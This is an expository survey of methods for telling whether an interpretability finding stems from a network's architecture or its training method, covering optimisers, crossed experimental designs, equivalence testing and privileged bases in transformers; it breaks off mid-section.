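# Testing whether a finding about a neural network comes from its architecture or from its training method

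## Architecture, training method and the problem of telling them apart

Apart from the data, the internal structure of a trained neural network depends on its architecture and its training method. An engineer first chooses the architecture, meaning the number of layers, the connections between them and the functions they apply. The training method then sets the values of the network's millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, often describe a structure they find as a property of the architecture, such as the transformer or the convolutional network. But if every network they examined went through the same kind of training, the structure may just as well come from the training. Statisticians call two possible causes confounded when the data cannot separate them. Training the same architecture by a different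 method and looking for the structure again helps to separate them, while examining more networks of the same sort does not.

### Weights, activations and the transformer

A neural network takes its input, such as the pixels of an image, as a list of numbers and processes it in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called activations. The weights are fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. The pattern of activations with which a network encodes an input is its representation of that input.

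Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on the training examples, and the training method adjusts the weights to lower that score. A random number, the seed, fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, so comparing them shows how much variation the seed alone causes.

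The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, splits text into short pieces (tokens) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Since the layers pass information to each other through it, much interpretability work on language models tries to determine what particular directions in it represent.

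### What an optimiser does

Most training methods rest on the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all weights after step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient, estimated from a small random batch of examples (hence "stochastic"). The learning rate $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step, and the minus sign makes the step go downhill.

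SGD with momentum puts a running average of recent gradients in place of the current one. In the form that *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) gives,

$$m_t = \gamma\, m_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, m_t$$

where $m_t$ is the average and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Where successive gradients agree, their effects accumulate; where they flip back and forth, they mostly cancel.

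Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, kept this average and added a second one, of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Adam computes its step from corrected versions of these two averages:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

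The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) serve the same purpose as $\gamma$ in the momentum rule. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where the superscript is an exponent, corrects this. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Every operation in Adam is element-wise, including the square, the root and the division, so each weight gets its own step size. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves a weight with a steady gradient of 10 by 0.01 and a weight with a steady gradient of 0.01 by 0.00001. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both weights by about 0.001. Kingma and Ba point out more generally that if every gradient grows by a factor $c$, then $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ both grow by $c$, and the step stays the same.

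If the coordinate system of the weights is rotated, SGD's whole training path rotates with it. Adam's path does not, because Adam squares the gradient entry by entry, which gives a different result in rotated coordinates. This makes Adam an obvious possible cause when a network has a privileged basis, meaning coordinate axes along which its activations behave differently from random directions.

An evolutionary method trains a network without gradients. It makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on the task and builds the next generation from the copies that score best.

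### Why the choice of method could matter

The choice of optimiser can matter for interpretability because a neural network's loss has many minima. If the loss were shaped like a single bowl, any sound optimiser would eventually reach the same lowest point, and the choice would affect only how long it took. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers still picture the loss as a bowl and so judge optimisers by speed. They argue that different optimisers take different paths and can settle in qualitatively different minima.

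In one demonstration, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network with a single hidden layer on three scrambled versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW (Adam with a slight shrinking of the weights at each step) and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes some account of how weights affect one another. From identical starting weights, Shampoo produced a representation that occupied fewer dimensions than those produced by the other two. They offer their examples as something close to thought experiments. The result shows that the choice of optimiser can change the representation a network learns, but a toy network trained on digits is little guide to how large such effects are in a language model.

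However, there is a serious argument that the optimiser plays only a minor role in generalisation. According to the volume hypothesis, weight settings that generalise well fill far more of weight space than other settings that fit the training data equally well.

*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) shows both possibilities. It restricts training to a random slice of weight space and tests how many dimensions the slice needs before training succeeds. Training succeeds only if the slice contains a low-loss solution and the optimiser finds it, and only the second condition depends on the optimiser. On a small convolutional network, the jump from failure to success was sharp with both AdamW and SGD, but SGD needed a slice with more dimensions. A researcher who had run only AdamW could have reported both the sharpness of the jump and the number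 of dimensions it required as properties of the network.

### What interpretability researchers claim to find

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research into the mechanisms behind a neural network's behaviour. Some claims in this field concern features, which are properties of the input that the network registers, such as a curve in an image. Others concern circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out part of a computation. Claims about representations are often geometric, for example that a single direction in a language model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. The results can be surprising, as when a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) was found to use a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

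Sharkey and colleagues hope to use such findings to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and to predict what a system will do in untested situations. The most ambitious claim they discuss is that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. To be useful, such findings must hold for the models that companies deploy, and companies are free to change how they train those models.

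The optimisers in common use change over time. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most common choices, while *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) lists Muon, a newer optimiser that exploits the matrix structure of most weights, as a recent default. The same paper finds, in a simplified setting, that SGD learns features one by one, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at an equal rate. Suppose an auditor has validated a direction in the residual stream as a warning signal on models trained with Adam. Switching to Muon should not change that direction if the architecture produces it, but could move or remove it if Adam does, even with the same architecture.

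According to Sharkey and colleagues, the vast majority of mechanistic work has covered three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They call it a somewhat open question whether the results generalise, and they add that research centred on transformers does not distinguish observations specific to transformers from those that would hold elsewhere. They are discussing generalisation to other architectures, but the same doubt applies when the architecture stays the same and the training changes.

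Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticized researchers for relying on intuition and attractive pictures, and called for specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Their first example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had shown that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the network's weights were randomized. Those maps reflected edges in the image more than anything the network had learned. Leavitt and Morcos therefore asked researchers to establish whether a result is a property of the interpretability method or of the system under study. Asking whether architecture or training produced a result makes sense only after the result has been shown to belong to the network.

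An experiment by Leavitt and Morcos comes close to answering the second question. It concerned class-selective neurons, which respond to one category of image much more than to others. Switching off such a neuron in a finished network shows only how that network performs without a part it learned to rely on, so they trained networks with an added loss term that discouraged selectivity. Selective neurons proved mostly unnecessary, and some networks performed better with less selectivity. Ordinary training therefore tended to produce high selectivity, but the architecture did not require it.

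### Cases where the confound came to light

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) tracked the weights of a transformer during training with AdamW. A single direction accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the total drift from the starting point and remained stable throughout. The structure disappeared when Xu replaced AdamW with optimisers of the SGD family, which suggests that it depends on the optimiser and not on the transformer architecture alone. Xu attributes it to momentum, which amplifies a weak but persistent bias in the gradients, and to Adam's rescaling, which damps the rest. However, the finding is about the path of training, and a different path does not necessarily produce a difference in the finished network that interpretability tools would detect.

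In many trained image classifiers, resetting whole layers to random values has little effect on the output. Earlier studies examined how this depends on the architecture and the difficulty of the task. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* held the architecture and training data constant, varied the training pipeline, and found that the pipeline strongly influences which layers are essential.

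Changing the optimiser can affect a result more than deliberately changing the architecture. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured a scaling exponent for the internal spectrum of GPT-2-style transformers. It compared the effect of replacing AdamW with another optimiser with that of halving the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) from 12 to 6 while keeping the parameter count fixed. The gain from changing the optimiser was larger in 28 of 30 comparisons. Halving the heads also changed which optimiser gave the largest exponent. An effect that depends on the combination of optimiser and architecture cannot be attributed to either alone.

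### A test without a settled name

Researchers have run this kind of comparison many times without agreeing on what to call it. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, describe it as disentangling the effects of architecture from those of optimisation, which is probably the clearest description. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* calls its swap of AdamW for SGD an optimizer-ablation sweep, where "ablation" is the usual word for removing or replacing one component to see what it contributed. The nearest term in interpretability is universality. Sharkey and colleagues define the universality hypothesis as the claim that different neural networks learn similar features and circuits, which is broader because the networks may differ in architecture, training or both.

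The obvious adjectives, "optimizer-agnostic" and "training-method-agnostic", don't seem to have an established use in this sense, and similar terms tend to mean something else. *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) uses "architecture-agnostic" for mathematical bounds that assume network size does not matter. Its appendix also reports that the paper's main pattern persists under several forms of SGD and under Adam, but gives this check no special name. *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* (2022) calls a family of optimizers "dataset-agnostic" because settings tuned on one set of images work on another. "Model-agnostic" already describes interpretability methods that ignore a model's internals.

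"Training-method-agnostic" is the most literal label for a finding that reappears when the same architecture learns the same task by a materially different method. The difference must be material because similar methods can share the feature that causes an effect. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) reported that its effects in models trained to compute greatest common divisors were "robust" and "universal" across optimisers. It also noted that some effects in deep learning do depend on the optimiser, notably grokking (sudden generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data). But all four of its optimiser settings were versions of Adam or AdamW, differing in details such as weight decay. Each of them rescales every coordinate separately, so an effect of that rescaling would have appeared under all four and looked independent of the optimiser.

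## How the test works and what it can show

Researchers have checked few interpretability findings on even a second training run with the same method, which is a weaker test than changing the method. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single point in its training. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, they typically do not know whether it would exist if training had started from another seed.

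### The procedure

The researcher first turns the finding into a number that anyone can compute for any network of that architecture. "Language models represent numbers periodically" is too vague for this. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, made one version of the claim measurable. They took the vectors with which a language model encodes the numbers from 0 to 999 and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to read off each number's remainder on division by $T$. Their score, Cohen's kappa, corrects the probe's accuracy for guessing:

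$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, or 100 per cent. With $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. A score of 85.4 per cent then means the probe predicts the last digit correctly about 87 per cent of the time.

The test should measure something that stays the same when only the seed changes. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others (2024) that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, but the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim about what neuron 347 in layer 8 does would probably fail under a new seed alone, so its failure under a new optimiser would not be evidence about the optimiser.

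It also helps to decide in advance what result will count as a failure. McCann (2026), an independent researcher, did so in the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which tried to account for every weight of a very small transformer. One threshold limited how far the network's outputs could differ from those of the algorithm it supposedly implemented. The measured difference was 1.74 times the limit, so McCann had to report a failure, even though the match could have been described as close if no limit had been set.

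The second arm uses the same architecture and data, but the learning rate should be tuned separately for each arm, because the same value gives steps of very different sizes under SGD and Adam. Both arms should get the same tuning effort. Otherwise, one network may lack the structure only because it never learned the task properly. Similarly, a badly initialised SGD arm can make random search look better than it is.

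If the two arms are tuned to different learning rates or batch sizes, a difference between them may come from those settings and not from the update rule. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reviews evidence that larger learning rates and smaller batches push training more strongly towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Running each arm at several learning rates would help to distinguish the effect of the learning rate from that of the update rule.

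The arms should also perform equally well when the researcher compares them. Training both for the same number of steps does not guarantee this, because one optimiser may be faster. For example, induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it last time, form abruptly early in training. After the same number of steps, one arm could have them while the other does not yet, and the researcher would mistake a difference in training speed for a difference in what the arms eventually learn. It is safer to compare the arms at the same loss on held-out data, or to plot the score against the loss throughout both runs. If the finding concerns a behaviour deliberately instilled through training, both arms should show it equally strongly.

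Finally, each arm needs several seeds. Biderman and colleagues observe that averaging over seeds means choosing to treat the differences between them as noise. That noise can be large. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW to add numbers of up to three digits, and the network suddenly generalised under one seed but never did under the other. Someone who ran only one seed per optimiser could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the optimiser. Testing a single network on thousands of inputs does not solve this problem, because it measures one run precisely but does not show how runs vary.

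### Three meanings of "inherent to the architecture"

Researchers who call a structure inherent to an architecture may mean any of three things: that every possible setting of the weights shows it, that most settings that fit the training data show it, or that the settings which common training methods reach show it. A network with only two weights is enough to separate them. It has two layers of one weight each and computes

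$$f(x) = w_2\, w_1\, x$$

Suppose the data call for a product of 4. Weights of 2 and 2 fit perfectly, but so do 8 and 0.5, or 100 and 0.04. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = s\,w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = s\,w_1$$

where $L$ is the loss and the factor $s$ is the same in both. If both weights start at 0.1, their gradients are equal, so an optimiser that applies the same rule to both will move them by the same amount. They remain equal at every step and finish at 2 and 2. A researcher who trained many such networks from this starting point would always find that the two layers share the work equally.

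That finding is true only of the weight settings that gradient-based training reaches from an equal start. Weights of 8 and 0.5 compute the same function but are not equal. Most settings that fit the data are also unequal, because the pairs whose product is 4 form a curve on which equal pairs are isolated points.

Larger networks have a version of this effect. Simon and colleagues describe a law for linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers. If $W_\ell$ is the table of weights in layer $\ell$, then

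$$W_\ell W_\ell^\top - W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$$

stays constant under gradient flow, the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the two-weight network this quantity is $w_1^2 - w_2^2$, which starts at zero and stays there. Later work traced the law to symmetries of the architecture, such as the fact that doubling one layer and halving the next leaves the output unchanged. The structure therefore needs both an architecture with the symmetry and a training method that follows the gradient.

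Some claims hold for every weight setting. In grouped-query attention, a design common in recent language models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values (the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them). Whatever the weights are, the heads in a group can use only that shared set. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports the stronger finding that models with this design concentrate whole tasks in one or a few heads. Sharing keys and values allows that concentration but does not force it, because training could still spread a task over many groups.

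| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight setting shows the structure | A proof from the architecture | One setting without it, even one built by hand |
| Most settings that fit the data show it | Its presence in most random draws that fit the data | Its absence from half or more of those draws |
| Common training methods reach settings that show it | Its survival under the methods in common use | Its absence under one of them in a well-run arm |

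The claim about most weight settings is the hardest to define. There are infinitely many settings, so "most" has a meaning only relative to a way of drawing the weights, such as from a Gaussian distribution of a certain width. Swapping optimisers tests the claim only indirectly, because an optimiser might favour solutions that are extremely rare among those that fit the training data. If it does, the result under that optimiser doesn't show whether the finding holds for typical solutions.

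A swap directly tests the claim about common methods, which is usually the claim that matters to people who have to inspect deployed models. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimiser changes the "effective expressivity" of a class of models, meaning the range of solutions it offers in practice. If they are right, the solutions an architecture permits are a poor guide to the ones training will find.

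### Why failure tells more than survival

If a network with the same architecture and data but a different training method lacks the structure, the architecture alone does not produce it, and the training must matter. One well-run test is enough to show this. It does not show whether the original method creates the structure or the new one suppresses it, as Leavitt and Morcos deliberately did when they penalised selective neurons. Testing a third method can help to decide. The architecture may still matter too, since the structure may need a particular architecture and a particular method together.

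If the structure survives a change of training method, more explanations remain open. It might still disappear under another method. The data or the task might force it on any system that learns them. Or the two methods might share the feature that produces the structure, as in the two-weight network. SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam all update two weights with equal histories in the same way, so the layers stay equal under every swap among them. Those swaps would wrongly suggest that the equality comes from the architecture. The random changes of an evolutionary method would almost certainly break it at the first step.

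Even the similarity of separately trained networks can come from the training method they share. Simon and colleagues cite a proof that, in deep linear networks, representations converge because of SGD's implicit regularisation, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

If a finding survives a change of training method, that is stronger evidence that it comes from the architecture when the methods have less in common. Replacing AdamW with SGD removes the separate step size for each weight. An evolutionary method removes the gradient as well, and drawing weights at random until they fit the data also removes the gradual search. However, a method that differs more from ordinary training is usually harder to bring to the same performance on the same task, so the test can end up comparing a good network with a poor one.

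### Varying the architecture as well

Changing only the training method cannot show that the architecture matters, because a structure that appears in one architecture under every method might appear in all other architectures too. In a crossed design, researchers train at least two architectures by each of at least two methods and measure every combination. The scores below are invented and represent the strength of some structure.

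| Invented example | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, architecture A | 40 | 38 |
| Case 1, architecture B | 5 | 6 |
| Case 2, architecture A | 40 | 5 |
| Case 2, architecture B | 5 | 5 |

In case 1 architecture A scores far above B whichever method trains it, which is an effect of the architecture. In case 2 the high score appears only where architecture A meets method 1, so the structure needs both. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction and measure it by how much the gap between the architectures changes when the method changes:

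$$I = (A_1 - B_1) - (A_2 - B_2)$$

Here $A_1$ is the score of architecture A under method 1, and so on. In case 1 the gap is 35 under method 1 and 32 under method 2, so $I$ is 3. In case 2 the gap falls from 35 to 0, so $I$ is 35.

Many comparisons fill only two of the four cells. Venkatesh compared Pythia, a family of research models with standard attention, with Qwen2.5, a family with grouped-query attention. One task required a model to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Disabling a single attention head did at least 80 per cent of the possible damage in every Qwen2.5 model, whereas two to five heads had to be disabled in the Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the attention design, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training recipe and how they split text into tokens.

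In the invented table, this amounts to measuring architecture A under method 1 and architecture B under method 2. The results would be 40 and 6 in case 1, and 40 and 5 in case 2. Those results are almost the same, even though only one of the cases is an effect of architecture. Venkatesh's explanation may well be correct, since sharing keys and values is a plausible mechanism. Testing it would require the experiment Venkatesh proposes, which compares matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

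Fu and colleagues trained three architectures with each of two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. The architectures were a transformer and two newer designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which process text using a running memory. Each network had about 300 million weights and was trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The scores are Cohen's kappa, in per cent, for reading off the last digit.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
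|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Muon's score was 13.3 points higher in the transformer and 8.1 points higher in Gated DeltaNet, but 3.4 points lower in Mamba-2. Someone who had tested only transformers would have concluded that Muon makes the digits easier to read, which would have been wrong, or at least premature, for Mamba-2. Each score averages only three random seeds, which is weak evidence for a difference as small as 3.4 points.

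The architecture had the larger effect. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed near 0 when trained on the same text with AdamW. Making it shallower did not help, but adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, did. This is good evidence of an architectural cause because it narrows the difference to one component that the researchers could add.

One finding in the same study held under every change of architecture and optimiser. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into regular waves, shows strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on, taken in order. The peaks appeared in all the networks, including the LSTM, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to those overall frequencies, which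 destroyed any relation between a number and its context. The peaks remained, but the probe performed no better than chance. Because the peaks appeared with every architecture and training method, the data was the likely source, but only an experiment that changed the data could show this.

### When two results count as the same

Suppose architecture A scores 40 under one training method and 38 under another, as in the invented case 1, and a standard statistical test finds no significant difference. This means only that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference, so it does not show that the finding is the same under both methods. The test can miss a real difference if there are too few seeds or if scores vary a lot between seeds.

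Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. The usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) sets out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*, starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests of this assumption, one for each direction, and may call the results equivalent only if both tests reject it.

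At the conventional 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With $n$ seeds in each arm, an observed difference $d$ and a standard deviation $s$ within each arm, the interval is

$$d \pm t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is about 1.7 here. Take the difference of $-2$ from the invented example, a standard deviation of 4 and a margin of 5 either way. Ten seeds per arm give an interval from about $-5.1$ to $1.1$. It reaches past $-5$, so the test fails. Twenty seeds per arm, with the same difference and the same spread, give about $-4.1$ to $0.1$, and the test passes. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case (the $p$-values are roughly 0.28 and 0.12), but only the larger experiment supports a claim of equivalence.

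With a hundred seeds per arm, the interval would shrink to about $-2.9$ to $-1.1$. An ordinary test would then detect a difference with confidence, but the results would still count as equivalent. Tomek and colleagues stress that these two findings are consistent, because a difference can be real and too small to matter.

The margin needs a justification. Tomek and colleagues suggest choosing it partly by asking how small a difference would still support the theory under test. In their example, if a drug weakens muscles by acidifying them, the muscle's pH should change by about 0.3, so a researcher might treat changes of less than 0.1 as negligible. In a crossed design, researchers can judge the margin against the gap between architectures. In the invented case 1, architecture A outscored architecture B by 35 under method 1, so a margin of 5 treats a training-method effect of up to a seventh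 of that gap as negligible.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared six image models trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with six trained on a larger version. It reported that the scale of the data had no effect on how widely other models shared their representations. The observed difference was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. But with six models in each group, a standard approximation gives a 90 per cent interval from about $-1.1$ to $0.8$ standard deviations. A substantial effect in either direction is still possible, so the result doesn't establish that scale has no effect.

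Equivalence testing has limits when applied to neural networks. Twenty runs per arm are practical for a small network but not for a large language model. The formula also works best when results scatter evenly around an average. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that, near the point where a new ability emerges, runs with different seeds can fall into separate clusters with different internal mechanisms. The average of two clusters may not describe any trained network, so the individual runs are worth showing as well.

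### Measures and explanations that mislead

Even a careful comparison goes wrong if it measures something other than what the claim is about. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch as one of four ways interpretability results fail, along with chance variation, an explanation that fits the network poorly, and several incompatible explanations that fit equally well. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The corresponding safeguard in AI is to run the same analysis on a network with randomised weights.

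The Fourier peaks are a case of mismatch. Researchers have taken them as a sign that a network has learned to sort numbers by their remainders, but Fu and colleagues prove that the peaks do not guarantee it. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is its remainder and $m$ counts whole blocks of $T$, and let the network encode it as

$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

The part $A\,r$ repeats every $T$ numbers and produces a peak at that period, however large $B$ is. If $B$ is small, numbers with the same remainder lie close together and a probe can separate them from the rest. As $B$ grows, they scatter and mix with the others until the probe does little better than chance. The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe score was near 0. Comparing only the peaks would therefore have missed the dependence on architecture and optimiser that the probe revealed.

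Measures that depend on the choice of coordinates can also mislead, because two networks can hold the same information along different directions. McCann tested this with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from which they can rebuild a network's activations. When a dictionary trained on one network was used on another that differed only in its seed, it did worse than predicting the average activation every time. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, it worked almost as well as on its own network. This held for the very small transformer and for nine versions of a 70-million-weight Pythia model, but McCann notes that nobody has yet tried it on models with 10 billion weights or more.

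If changing only the seed rotates the activations this much, comparing two training methods direction by direction will always find a difference. Rotating one network to match the other before the comparison solves this problem for most findings. But it would invalidate a test for a privileged basis, where the claim is that certain axes are special. Such a claim has to be tested by computing a single summary number, such as the kurtosis of the activations, in each network's original coordinates and then comparing the results.

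The most awkward problem is that one network may have many valid explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* using the statistical idea of identifiability, which means that only one candidate explanation meets the criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. They also started from given algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might run. Two different algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

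The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, which suggests that richer tasks constrain the explanation more. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models and that large language models may behave differently, but they see no reason to assume so without evidence.

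When researchers compare training methods, this creates both false differences and false matches. A researcher may find one circuit in the network trained with Adam and a different one in the network trained with SGD, and conclude that the optimiser changed the mechanism. But both circuits may exist in both networks, with the search procedure happening to return a different one each time. The better test is to check whether the explanation found in one network is also valid in the other. Where thousands of explanations are valid, though, an explanation can pass this test by luck. Trying it on networks that should not contain the mechanism gives some idea of how often that happens.

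### From a yes-or-no question to one of scope

A finding that survives the test is supported only across the conditions that someone has tried, so a plain yes or no about whether it belongs to the architecture will usually claim too much. Simon and colleagues list, among the open problems of their field, the sense in which large models trained differently learn similar representations. They pose a more manageable question: what is the largest range of experimental settings over which this convergence holds? They call such ranges "representation universality classes". The term "universality class" comes from physics, where systems as different as a magnet and a boiling fluid can belong to one class because they obey the same laws near a critical point.

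The answer will depend on how one measures similarity. Simon and colleagues mention several methods, such as comparing which inputs lie close together in each network or joining the first half of one network to the second half of another. These methods capture different aspects of a representation, and recent work they cite found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on which one is used. The definition of a universality class therefore has to include the measure of similarity as well as the architectures, data and training methods.

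*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives another reason to think in terms of scope. It criticises the strong view that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one best representation of the world. That view seems to imply that any representation other systems don't share is noise. The alternative is that, for systematic reasons, some systems share representations that others lack. A crossed design can detect this, because a structure that appears reliably in some cells and never in others is not noise.

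The two findings of Fu and colleagues differ in scope. Fourier peaks appear in every network trained on ordinary text, whatever the architecture or optimiser, because the frequencies of numbers in the text are enough to produce them. Readable remainders appear in transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 under both Muon and AdamW, but not in an LSTM without residual connections or in a transformer trained on text that no longer links numbers to their context. It is unknown whether they would also appear in a transformer trained without gradients.

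## Replacing one gradient-based optimiser with another

Adam and SGD both follow the gradient and differ only in how they turn it into steps, so swapping one for the other is a small change to the training method. In large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have far larger values than the rest, although nothing in the transformer's mathematics seems to distinguish them. These large coordinates are among the most conspicuous structures in transformers, yet swapping the optimiser is enough to remove them.

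### Why the coordinates should be arbitrary

Suppose $h$ is the residual-stream vector for one token. A layer reads it through a table of weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result back through another table, $W_{\text{out}}$. Now choose any rotation $R$, and write $R^\top$ for the rotation that undoes it. Replace $h$ by $Rh$, every $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$ and every $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$. Each layer then receives

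$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,h = W_{\text{in}}\,h$$

which is exactly what it received before. The rotated network computes the same function with completely different coordinates, so a researcher has no reason to expect coordinate 347 to mean anything in particular. A feature should lie along some arbitrary direction and spread thinly over all the coordinates. With 1,280 of them, each would typically carry about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3 per cent, of the feature's size.

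Real models do not look like this. Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) pointed out that these outliers raise two questions: what they represent, and why they line up with the coordinate axes at all. The second question is just as puzzling as the first, because something must have broken the symmetry between one direction and another.

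### Measuring a privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, first counted outliers, meaning single values above 6 or below −6. In a 200-million-parameter transformer, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that produced at least one outlier over a batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, however, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a vector with $d$ coordinates that average about zero, it is

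$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

If 99 of 100 coordinates are 1 or −1 and the last is 10, the squares average 1.99 and the fourth powers average 100.99, so the kurtosis is $100.99 / 1.99^2$, or about 25.5. If the last coordinate were also 1, the kurtosis would be 1. As the last coordinate grows without limit, the kurtosis approaches 100, the number of coordinates.

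A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the activations of a network without a privileged basis should have about the same kurtosis. Sampling each coordinate from a Gaussian and rescaling the result gives a random direction. If every feature has a random direction, the activation vector is a sum of such vectors, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. A kurtosis near 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features could happen to have Gaussian activations.

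In the 200-million-parameter model, the activations' kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation preserves all the information, so the heavy tails were specific to the original axes.

### Ruling out causes in the network

The obvious suspect within the transformer was LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the residual-stream vector before a layer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the average over all coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one learned scale, $a$, for the whole vector:

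$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; a\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The denominator depends only on the vector's length, which rotation does not change. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

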